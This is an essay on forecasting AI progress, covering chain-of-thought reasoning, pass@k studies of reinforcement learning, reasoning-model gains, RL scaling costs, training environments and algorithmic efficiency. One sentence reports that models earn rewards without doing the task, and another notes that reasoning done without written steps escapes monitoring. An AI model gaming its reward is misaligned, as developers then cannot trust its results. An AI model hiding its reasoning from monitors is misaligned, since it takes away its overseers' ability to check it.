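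The theory also concerns inputs that grow without limit, while a GSM8K problem takes only a few steps, which a model with dozens of layers might be able to do in a single pass. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* labels its mathematics tests "P-complete", a term for the hardest problems in the polynomial-time class, but a finite set of school exercises can't have that property. If a model fails at such an exercise when it answers immediately, the more likely reason is that it didn't learn in training to do the whole calculation in a single pass.

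The results in that paper still match the broad pattern. Across three models, written steps raised scores by an average of about 60 points on GSM8K and on the harder MATH test. The average gains were only 3.2 points on MMLU and 1.4 on ARC, which mostly test knowledge. A stronger version of the theory, that written steps would lower scores on these shallower tests, was wrong. On HumanEval, a programming test, written steps lowered one model's score by 28.7 points and raised another's by 23.2, so the need for serial computation is clearly not the only influence on how much they help.

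Developers can also add serial computation inside the network. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses looped transformers, which run the same layers several times before producing a token. In *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses this technique. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. In Aschenbrenner's scheme, a looped network would count as a better base model and a longer chain of thought as unhobbling, even though both address the same lack of serial steps.

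### One try or 256

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki describes the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models" to form chains of thought. To find out whether this training also adds ability, researchers need to know what the base model could do beforehand.

A single attempt is a poor guide, because a language model picks its words partly at random and may solve a problem on one try but not the next. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If the chance of success on each try is p, then for one problem

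pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, the chance that it fails 256 times in a row is 0.98^256, or about 0.6%. Its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is right, is therefore about 99.4%, although someone who asked it only once would probably conclude that it could not solve the problem.

In this invented example, training makes a model much better on average but reduces the number of problems it can solve.

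| | Problem A, per try | Problem B, per try | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99.4% |
| Trained model | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right. At k = 1 the trained versions were ahead, in some cases by nearly 30%. As k reached the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On one set of university science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at k = 128.

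In Yue and colleagues' own training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5, while pass@256 fell. Trained models give less varied answers, which could explain the fall, so they added randomness to restore the variety to the base model's level. The trained model still did worse than the base model when both were given many attempts.

They concluded that the training makes a model find good reasoning more often but does not teach it new reasoning. They also found that the base model gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions, meaning it could easily have produced them. That check covered only two problems, with 16 solutions from each model, so the pass@k curves are much stronger evidence. In the programming and image tests, the starting models had already received some post-training, so those results do not show what a true base model could do.

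Distillation, in which developers fine-tune a model on solutions written by a stronger one, gave the opposite result. A 7-billion-parameter model that learned from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above its base model at every k. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues that no post-training, distillation included, can bring out a capability that pre-training did not supply. That claim is hard to reconcile with the distillation result unless "capability" means something so basic that every competent base model already has it.

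### Replies to the pass@k result

Some critics suspected that correct answers were lucky guesses. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), one of the tests Yue and colleagues used, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would produce the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the working for the hardest problems the models had solved. On AIME, the base model had sound working at least once for five of six problems, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the trained model did for four of six. On GSM8K, the counts were 24 of 25 and 23 of 25. The programming results are also hard to attribute to luck, since a program has to pass a set of tests.

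Six problems are too few to settle the matter. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Xumeng Wen and colleagues, 2025) counted a try as successful only if a grading model accepted both the answer and the reasoning. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model kept its lead over the base model on AIME even at large k. This suggests that the base model probably caught up on AIME partly through lucky answers, although the stricter count depends on how reliably the grading model judges reasoning.

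Others thought the training had been too short. For *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia used reinforcement learning to train a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science questions and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the starting model had failed in every attempt, and it improved most where the starting model had been weakest. This shows that long reinforcement learning can extend a model's range, but the starting model was a product of distillation, so the experiment doesn't compare the result with an ordinary base model.

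Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, designed a test in which they knew exactly which skills the model had. They invented operations on strings of letters, gave them meaningless names and taught the model each one separately. Reinforcement learning on combinations of two operations then let the model handle longer combinations that it had never practised, while fine-tuning on the same data did not. By any ordinary standard, the model had gained a new ability to combine operations it already knew.

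Both sides could be right, given how the training works. A developer might sample eight solutions to each problem and reinforce the correct ones. If the model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each try, about 15% of these batches contain a correct solution. If the chance is one in 10,000, fewer than one batch in a thousand does, and the model learns almost nothing from that problem. A short run therefore mostly strengthens what the model could already do. In a longer run, progress on easy problems can make harder ones solvable often enough to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, a deliberately chosen order of training problems, can take a model beyond what its base model could do.

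On long tasks, better reliability can also amount to new ability. Suppose a model gets each step right 90% of the time and training raises this to 99%. On a 20-step problem, the chance of getting every step right rises from 12% to 82%, and pass@k would show that the model could already solve the problem before the training. On a 200-step problem, the chance rises from less than one in a billion to 13%, and no practical number of tries would have produced a correct solution before the training. Real models can notice and fix some of their errors, so their success rates fall less steeply with length than in this example. Still, reinforcement learning is least likely to look like a source of new ability when it is tested on short problems, such as those in mathematics.

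Saying that a model "could" solve a problem also means less as k, the number of tries, grows. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of tries even random typing would produce a correct proof, and they defend their limits of 128 to 1,024 as practical. But a model with a 2% success rate gives about five correct answers in 256 tries, and the user has to pick them out from about 250 wrong ones, so the base model's ability is useless if nothing can check the answers.

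### Competence and performance

Linguists have faced a similar problem. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge in real situations, where memory is limited and attention wanders. For example, "The key the guard the mayor hired lost opened the gate" follows the rules of English, but most people stumble over it. With a pencil, they can use the grammar they already know to work out that the mayor hired the guard, the guard lost the key and the key opened the gate.

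Chaz Firestone (2020) applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. Firestone argued that a machine may fail because of a constraint that has little to do with what it has learned, and that researchers should put people and machines under comparable constraints before drawing conclusions. By this standard, a model that must answer at once should be compared with a person who must do the same, not with one who has time and paper.

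This supports part of what Aschenbrenner meant by a handicap. But psychologists can test a person's knowledge of grammar in many ways that put little strain on memory. In a neural network, the same weights store the knowledge and do the processing, so it is much less clear where competence ends. An independent test is therefore needed to answer the critics who said that talk of handicaps could excuse any failure.

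Three questions give a workable test of whether a limit was a handicap: whether the fix takes few resources, whether it gives the model new information, and whether it works across many tasks. All three are necessary. Giving a student an answer key takes few resources, but it supplies the answers. An internet connection helps with many tasks, but it brings in facts the model never learned. A prompt that helps with only one puzzle may contain its author's solution to that puzzle.

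| Fix | Cost | New information | Range of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | One sentence to set up, but longer answers | None about the problem | Most problems with several steps |
| Calculator | A little fine-tuning, or a scaffold | The results of the sums | Problems with arithmetic in them |
| Reinforcement learning | From modest to very large | Which of the model's own attempts were right | Varies with the training problems |

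For a large model in 2022, chain of thought nearly passes every part of the test. Kojima and colleagues used the same sentence for every task, and it contained no hint about any of them. The longer answers are a drawback, and they are also the source of the extra computation. Chain of thought fails the test for small models of that time, because the same prompt made them perform worse.

Whether a calculator reveals a model's ability or adds to it can depend on which ability is tested. If a model sets up a word problem correctly but gets the multiplication wrong, a calculator removes a handicap on its ability to solve word problems. It doesn't reveal a hidden ability to do mental arithmetic, because the model is no better at multiplication than before.

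Reinforcement learning most clearly counts as unhobbling when a short run on a few thousand problems greatly improves the model's first answer and the base model could already solve the same problems within a few tries. The only information the training adds is whether each attempt succeeded. Over a long run this information adds up, much as a player can become strong at chess by learning only who won each game. When the training takes a large share of a developer's compute and produces solutions that the base model almost never reaches, it no longer makes sense to say that it removes a handicap. Distillation does not qualify even in a short run, because the teacher's solutions contain methods that the student may lack.

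### Reasoning without writing

Base models are also getting better at reasoning without written steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, reports that base models with lower perplexity, meaning they predict text better, reason better without a chain of thought, and that some changes to the network's design also help.

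draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that the two improve together. Both works focus on safety, because people can't read reasoning that a model never writes down. Gould, Ward and colleagues measured the same ability with more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks, including mathematics, code, puzzles and strategy. As Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, they expressed the results as a time horizon for tasks that a model has to answer immediately.

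As pre-training improves, a model loses less by answering at once on any fixed task. If Astra's depth is still within a factor of two of GPT-4's, much of the improvement since 2023 must come from making better use of each forward pass, as an experienced accountant can do in one step what takes a trainee three. Longer tasks still require more serial steps than one pass allows, and developers keep moving on to longer tasks.

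The gain from chain of thought therefore depends on both the base model and the test, so forecasters can't add it as a fixed amount to base-model progress. A better base model gains less from written steps on an old test, because it already gets more of the answers right without them, but it can gain more on a harder test, because it makes fewer mistakes in each step.

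## Reasoning models: a single jump or a lasting source of progress

OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. The company used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to use much longer chains of thought effectively, and its scores in mathematics and science jumped. Forecasters then had to decide whether to treat that jump as a one-time gain or expect more like it.

### How much training o1 was worth

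In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated how much more pre-training GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. Their estimate is a compute-equivalent gain (CEG), which they calculated in four steps:

1. Collect the training compute and test scores of several models from one family, such as OpenAI's GPT series.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve that gives the expected score for each amount of pre-training compute.
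3. Find the amount of compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score.
4. Divide it by the training compute of the ordinary model that the reasoning model probably came from.

On a simple S-shaped curve, each order of magnitude (OOM) of compute adds a fixed amount, b, to the log-odds of a correct answer. If the ordinary model lies on the curve, then

CEG = 10^((log-odds with reasoning − log-odds without) / b)

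In a hypothetical example, the ordinary model scores 50%, a log-odds of 0, and the reasoning model scores 75%, a log-odds of 1.10. If b is 1.15, the gain is 10^(1.10/1.15), or about 9.

Ho and Berg's actual result was also about 9, for o1 at its high reasoning setting on the science test GPQA Diamond. They repeated the calculation on two mathematics tests, with other OpenAI models, and with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. A gain of 10 is 1 OOM, or two years of algorithmic progress at Aschenbrenner's rate. The developers probably used less than 20% more training compute to achieve it.

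Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without "extended thinking", so Ho and Berg could compare the two modes using the same weights. Training and longer thinking contributed about equally, so a tenfold gain would be a factor of about 3 from each. But even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the gain credited to training came from longer answers. Extended thinking multiplied the number of tokens by a further 10 to 20.

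Ho and Berg had other doubts. They had few data points, some models may have seen the test questions in training, and they were guessing that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. They also ignored improvements in pre-training methods. The newer models on the curve were trained with better methods as well as more compute, so the curve makes compute look more effective than it was and probably understates the gain from reasoning.

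The improvement was broader than most of those in the 2023 survey. Only about 10% of the benchmarks with suitable pairs of models showed essentially no gain, and scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 percentage points. Reasoning barely helped with creative writing or with guessing where a photograph was taken. But benchmarks mostly consist of tasks with answers that are easy to check, and such tasks suit reasoning models best.

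### Two ways to project the gain

One view is that there is a fixed stock of improvements to find, and that developers find the biggest and easiest ones first. A simple formula for this is

U(t) = U_max(1 − e^(−kt))

where U(t) is the total gain after t years, U_max is the size of the stock and k is how fast developers use it up.

The other view is that the gains recur, because each stronger model makes new techniques worthwhile. For example, chain-of-thought prompting in 2022 made small models worse but large ones much better. In early 2025, Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI described reasoning models as continuous with earlier innovations. He expected developers to find other ways to use more inference compute, such as training models to work in teams. In the simplest version of this view, the gain is the same every year.

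The numbers in this table are invented. The fixed stock is 2 OOMs with k = 0.5, and the recurring gain is 0.4 OOMs a year.

| Year | Gain from a fixed stock (OOMs) | Recurring gain (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Total | 1.84 | 2.00 |

After two years, the fixed stock has produced more. After five years, the totals are almost the same, but the gains in the fifth year differ by a factor of nearly four. Fast early progress is therefore no reason to expect the gains to last, and a forecaster needs to know whether the yearly gain is shrinking.

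The two views also fit into one equation, in which the rate of improvement at any moment is k(U_max − U). They differ on whether progress in base models keeps raising U_max. In the first view, U_max never changes. If stronger models instead raise it by 0.4 OOMs a year, the yearly gain eventually settles at 0.4 OOMs.

### The trend since 2024

The most direct test is Epoch AI's report *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), which covers four measures: an index combining many benchmarks, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a test of machine-learning code. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each measure, checked how well each curve predicted later results, then added more data and repeated this.

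On every measure except WeirdML, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

A fixed stock could easily explain the jump, but the steeper trend after it is harder to reconcile with a small stock that developers use up quickly. With the invented numbers above, the pace of gains would have fallen by more than half in the 19 months between o1 and the report, yet a straight line still fitted the reasoning models well. A large stock that runs down slowly is still possible. If k were 0.1, the pace would have fallen by only about 15%, which would be hard to see in so few data points.

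WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change. The other three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically, and progress may not have sped up as much in other areas.

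The researchers could not isolate the cause of the acceleration. Within a few months, developers of the leading models began using more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer, and training models to write out their reasoning. Because these changes happened at about the same time, comparing old and new models can't separate their effects. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted the results well, so there may not have been a sudden break.

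The timing is uncertain too. In a short note on the same combined index, Epoch AI estimated that progress sped up from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024, five months before o1. It also estimated that the trend in METR's time horizon became 40% faster in October 2024. If the earlier date is right, something besides reasoning models must have contributed.

### Paying for longer answers

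A developer pays for training once, however many people use the model, but longer answers add to the cost of every use. It therefore matters how much of the gain from reasoning models depends on longer answers.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, analyzed Epoch AI's data on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote longer answers even with extended thinking off. To correct for this, Ord drew a line through its scores at different answer lengths and estimated what it would have scored with answers as short as those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He credited any improvement at that length to training and the rest to longer thinking.

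| Test | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH Level 5, the full gain took about 30 times as many tokens, so each answer cost about 30 times as much. The straight line may exaggerate the split on Mock AIME, where scores started near zero, but longer answers still contributed more when Ord used an S-shaped curve.

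These percentages are good evidence about who pays for the gain, but they don't mean that training mattered little. Without the training, a model could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens. Most of the gain needed both training and longer answers, just as the gain from a new scaffold can depend on a new model that can use it well. Ord's method assigns that shared part to longer answers.

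Epoch AI's reply to Ord, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer outputs useful, but disputes how long the higher cost lasts. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. Because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, the cost fell only by a factor of about 3 in those eight months. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that such costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, as developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones, teach models to reason more concisely and buy better chips.

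At that rate, a 30-fold increase in cost would disappear in about one and a half to two years. That helps users who are happy with last year's abilities, but those who want the newest ones still pay the higher price. Epoch AI also warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work, so the real savings may be smaller.

The supply of inference is growing as well. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year. At that rate, every task could get 30 times as much computation in a little over two years if the number of tasks stayed the same. It would take longer if more people used AI for more tasks.

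Ord raised a related worry about agents in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025). METR's time horizons measure the length of tasks a model can complete, but not whether the model is worth paying for. Using a METR chart of performance against cost, he estimated what models cost per hour of human work they could replace. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, which was the chart's rate for a human engineer. o3 cost $350 an hour at its full time horizon of an hour and a half.

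Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising, and noted that the OpenAI figures rested on estimated prices that might be several times too high. His method also overstates the hourly cost, because it divides the costs on the chart, which are spending limits for each task, by the model's time horizon. That horizon depends partly on the model's successes at longer tasks, so the limit has to be high enough to pay for those tasks too.

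In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that the cost of using models can rise because they are doing larger tasks. Suppose using one model costs $5 for a job that a person would do for $100, and using the next costs $40 for an $800 job. The cost is eight times higher, but it is still 5% of what a person would charge, so this kind of progress can continue without models becoming more expensive than people. If using the second model cost $400 instead, that would be half of what a person would charge, leaving little room for another such increase.

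Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was affordable, with some exceptions such as gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The data he used to illustrate his argument were invented, so they show what to measure but not what the results would be.

### When reinforcement learning stops being cheap

Reinforcement learning at first produced large gains for the money because developers had spent so little on it. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord tried to estimate what happens as spending grows, starting from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. The charts show scores on the AIME mathematics competition rising from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning.

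Each OOM of inference therefore added about 30 points, and each OOM of reinforcement learning added about half that. At the reinforcement learning rate, going from 20% to 80% takes nearly 4 OOMs, which Ord rounds to a factor of 10,000. A later OpenAI chart supports this estimate. Scores rose from 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning grew 10,000-fold from an early version of o1 to o3. At these rates, ten times as much reinforcement learning raises scores about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens.

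That is worthwhile only while reinforcement learning is a small part of total training compute. The table shows the effect of a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, with pre-training compute set at 1.

| Reinforcement learning before | Total before | Total after | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09× |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8× |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5× |
| 10 | 11 | 101 | 9.2× |

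Ord thought that the first reasoning models were near the top row. A chart from xAI suggested its Grok 4 had reached the third row in July 2025, with as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Some developers may have started with more reinforcement learning than Ord thought. In May 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI reported an estimate that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 cost about $1 million, or 20% of the cost of pre-training its base model.

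Josh You also estimated how soon growth would have to slow. OpenAI increased its compute for reasoning training tenfold in the four months between o1 and o3. If developers kept up this pace, reasoning would take up most of their training compute within perhaps a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which grows about 4 times a year, so the next tenfold increase would take about 20 months instead of four.

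Each operation also costs more in reinforcement learning than in pre-training, because the model spends much of the time generating answers, which uses chips inefficiently. In its March 2026 cost estimates, Epoch AI assumed that developers get 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed in pre-training and 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord offers a reason for the poor returns. In pre-training, a model gets feedback on every token it predicts. In reinforcement learning, it may write a million tokens and then learn only whether it succeeded, so it gets roughly a millionth as much information per unit of compute. This explains why reinforcement learning takes so much compute, but a constant disadvantage would not make the returns to each further order of magnitude of compute smaller.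 The returns would shrink only if the disadvantage grew, as it would if developers kept moving to longer tasks.

In October 2025, Ord expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning from low-compute reinforcement learning. By November, in the preprint *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he allowed for "another jump or two". He also estimated that a gain equal to one whole GPT generation would take a million times more reinforcement learning. He based that figure on the exchange rate between training and inference found in research on Hex and similar work, so it is much less reliable than the comparison between OpenAI's charts.

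Epoch AI replied that even the 10,000-fold figure rests on a few points read from charts with no numbers on the compute axis. Ord's preprint had already partly addressed this by reproducing a version of the o1 chart with relative values marked. Epoch AI's stronger objection is that, in one smaller experiment, a better training method more than doubled the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. If OpenAI's methods improved as much after o3, a 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning would now achieve what once took a 10,000-fold increase.

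Epoch AI also pointed out that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks, including many of METR's, that they could not do before with any amount of thinking. For those tasks, there is no exchange rate between training and inference. Ord's figures are good evidence that the high early returns to reinforcement learning were temporary, but weak evidence that progress will stall when those returns end, because a small change in the slope makes a large difference.

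### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's 2025 releases suggest that a model could improve on its predecessor without using more compute in its final training run. In February, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. Josh You told Transformer, in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that he believed OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model. GPT-5, released in August, did better than GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, although OpenAI probably used less compute for its final training run.

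Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop in training compute to new post-training methods. Before reasoning models, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The new methods let them get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could match a model that had cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train.

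OpenAI could have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time, experiments and training data than it had, and competitors were already ahead in coding. Epoch AI expected the reduction in compute to be temporary. Once post-training takes up a large part of a model's training compute, tripling it means nearly tripling the total, so the developer again needs more chips. On this account, GPT-5 used less compute because OpenAI had found a way to improve models with less of it, and post-training had not yet grown to a large part of the total.

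### One set of tasks at a time

Besides chips, reinforcement learning needs tasks for the model to practise on, a place to do them and a way to grade the results. Developers call the combination an environment. It might be a copy of a spreadsheet program in which the model has to build a table, with software that checks the table against a correct one.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that models get good at what they practise and that developers now have to add abilities one at a time. He quotes the researcher Zhengdong Wang, who said larger models used to bring "bundles of capabilities", whereas "now we put in the work to unlock each one". Reed also says that Mechanize, which builds environments, has one engineer spend about a week on a single failure seen in a leading model.

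If Reed is right, neither projection above describes the gains well. The gains would depend on how many environments developers build and how far the skills transfer to other work. They could continue for years, but each would require its own investment.

Chris Barber and Epoch AI's Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and environment companies and reported rough prices. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, while a good copy of a complex product such as Slack could cost about $300,000. They also cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year.

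Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates what it costs to train on one task. If a model makes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, using the task in one training run costs $480. Using it in five runs costs $2,400. At $1,000 a task, $1 billion would buy a million tasks, and training on them would cost another $2.4 billion. Mechanize sells environments and uses the estimate to argue for buying better ones, but the arithmetic shows why a badly made task is expensive even at a low purchase price.

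The people Barber and Denain interviewed said the main difficulty was making more tasks without letting quality drop, so money may not be the tightest limit. Models find ways to earn the reward without doing the task, so builders have to test and repair each grader many times.

The interviews also support the view that gains recur. Several interviewees wanted tasks on which the model already succeeds at least 2% to 3% of the time, and developers drop the ones it has nearly mastered. A stronger model can therefore make new gains by training on harder tasks, but somebody has to supply those tasks.

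How far each skill transfers is still unclear. Progress on WeirdML did not accelerate, which fits Reed's argument, and one environment builder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks transfer less well than others. But Ho and Berg found improvements on about nine in ten benchmarks after developers had concentrated on mathematics and code, which is hard to explain if each skill has to be trained separately. Most likely, reasoning skills transfer widely among tasks with clear answers, while tasks such as using a particular company's software need more specific training.

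### Unhobbling or more compute

How a forecaster should count reinforcement learning is a separate question from whether it adds ability or only brings it out. The first round of reinforcement learning fits Aschenbrenner's description of unhobbling well. For a small added training cost, OpenAI got an improvement equivalent to about ten times as much pre-training by removing a specific limit, the inability to make good use of a long chain of thought.

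Later rounds look more like compute scaling. Noam Brown of OpenAI, in his lecture slides *RL for LLMs* (2026), calls reasoning models "a new dimension for scaling". He argues that developers had made training much bigger while a ChatGPT answer without reasoning still cost less than a cent, so they had plenty of room to spend more on each answer. A developer who uses ten times as many chips for reinforcement learning, or lets the model write ten times as many tokens, is getting progress from more computation, much as the builders of GPT-4 did.

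A forecast should therefore count the discovery of reasoning models once, at about 1 OOM on Epoch AI's central estimate, and include the compute used for reinforcement learning in training compute. It should count spending on longer answers separately, because users pay for it again with every task. The remaining sources of progress, better training methods and new environments, are the most likely to keep producing gains after the cheap compute has run out. Under this method, the 2024 jump counts as unhobbling, but much of the faster trend since then should probably be attributed to compute.

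## The dispute over what algorithmic efficiency already includes

Algorithmic efficiency and unhobbling both describe progress that does not come from more training compute. Whether a forecaster can add one to the other depends on how researchers measured efficiency. Post-training hardly changes how well a model predicts ordinary text, but it greatly changes its benchmark scores. An efficiency figure based on benchmarks therefore already includes much of what Aschenbrenner called unhobbling.

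### Measuring efficiency with images and text

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) calculated how much less training computation later networks needed to match AlexNet, which had transformed image recognition in 2012. A network matched AlexNet when its top five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the test images. EfficientNet, from 2019, reached this level with 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half the computation per pass, so efficiency had risen 44-fold, doubling about every 16 months.

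The result depends on how long the baseline model, AlexNet, was trained. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

Hernandez and Brown also multiplied efficiency by compute, as later forecasters did. The largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018 and efficiency grew 25-fold, so effective compute grew 7.5-million-fold. But they thought this probably missed the larger part of progress. Researchers can measure how much less compute a level of performance requires only after an earlier system has reached that level, so the method leaves out the advances that first made it possible. For example, they guessed that an older game-playing program might have needed 1,000 times as much compute or more to match AlphaGo at the board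 game Go.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the estimate that most forecasters use for language models. They collected results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. The measure was loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the words that actually come next. In simplified form, they fitted the equation

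L = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

where L is the loss, N_eff is the effective size of the model and D_eff is the effective amount of training text. Each is the real quantity multiplied by a factor that grows steadily with the calendar year. If newer models have a lower loss than older ones of the same size with the same amount of text, the equation attributes the difference to better methods.

Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of training text, so the two growth rates add. If effective size doubled every 24 months and effective text every 12 months, efficiency would double every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8. Ho and colleagues' actual estimate was also about 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. At that rate, efficiency grows by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, per year, which most writers round to 3.

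From 2014 to 2023, that trend compounds to a gain of about 22,000-fold. The data don't directly show a gain of even 10,000-fold. The equation also assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth up to nine times too fast. The method also can't distinguish between a model learning more from the same text and a model being trained on better text.

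### What a text-based measure leaves out

Ho and colleagues deliberately excluded post-training enhancements, but their test, which measures how well a model predicts the next word of Wikipedia articles, would have excluded most of them anyway. If a developer trains a base model on human ratings, teaches it to reason at length and gives it a web browser, the model will answer far more questions correctly. But it will probably be no better at predicting the next word of a Wikipedia article, and may be slightly worse, because its training now favours helpful answers over encyclopedia prose. Longer context is a partial exception, since the earlier pages of a document help the model predict the later ones.

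Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used benchmarks instead. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale with a method similar to Bulut's:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

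On this scale, GPT-4o's capability is 1.77 and o1's is 2.28 at its high reasoning setting. The best models improved by about 0.55 a year, so the step from GPT-4o to o1 counts as about 11 months of progress. Most of that step came from reasoning training and longer answers, which would barely change the results of a text prediction test. The scale also reflects some scaffolding, because many of the scores came from outside sources that used different scaffolds for different models.

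The researchers then estimated efficiency by comparing capability with training compute. Their main method gave a growth rate of 6 times a year, and two other methods gave 10 and 20 times. Even these figures only partly include post-training. Developers publish little about how much compute they use for it, and models without a compute estimate cannot be included in the calculation.

### Counting the same gain twice

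In this hypothetical example, a forecaster estimating how fast effective compute is growing adds a separate factor of 3 a year for unhobbling.

| Yearly growth | Efficiency measured on text | Efficiency measured on benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4× | 4× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× | 10× |
| Compute and efficiency together | 12× | 40× |
| Separate factor for unhobbling | 3× | 3× |
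| Total | 36× | 120× |

With the text-based measure, the extra factor adds the post-training gains that the measure leaves out, and the total is 36. With the benchmark-based measure, the 10 already includes those gains, so applying the extra factor counts them twice and gives 120 instead of the correct 40. The two correct totals, 36 and 40, are close, as expected, because they describe the same progress.

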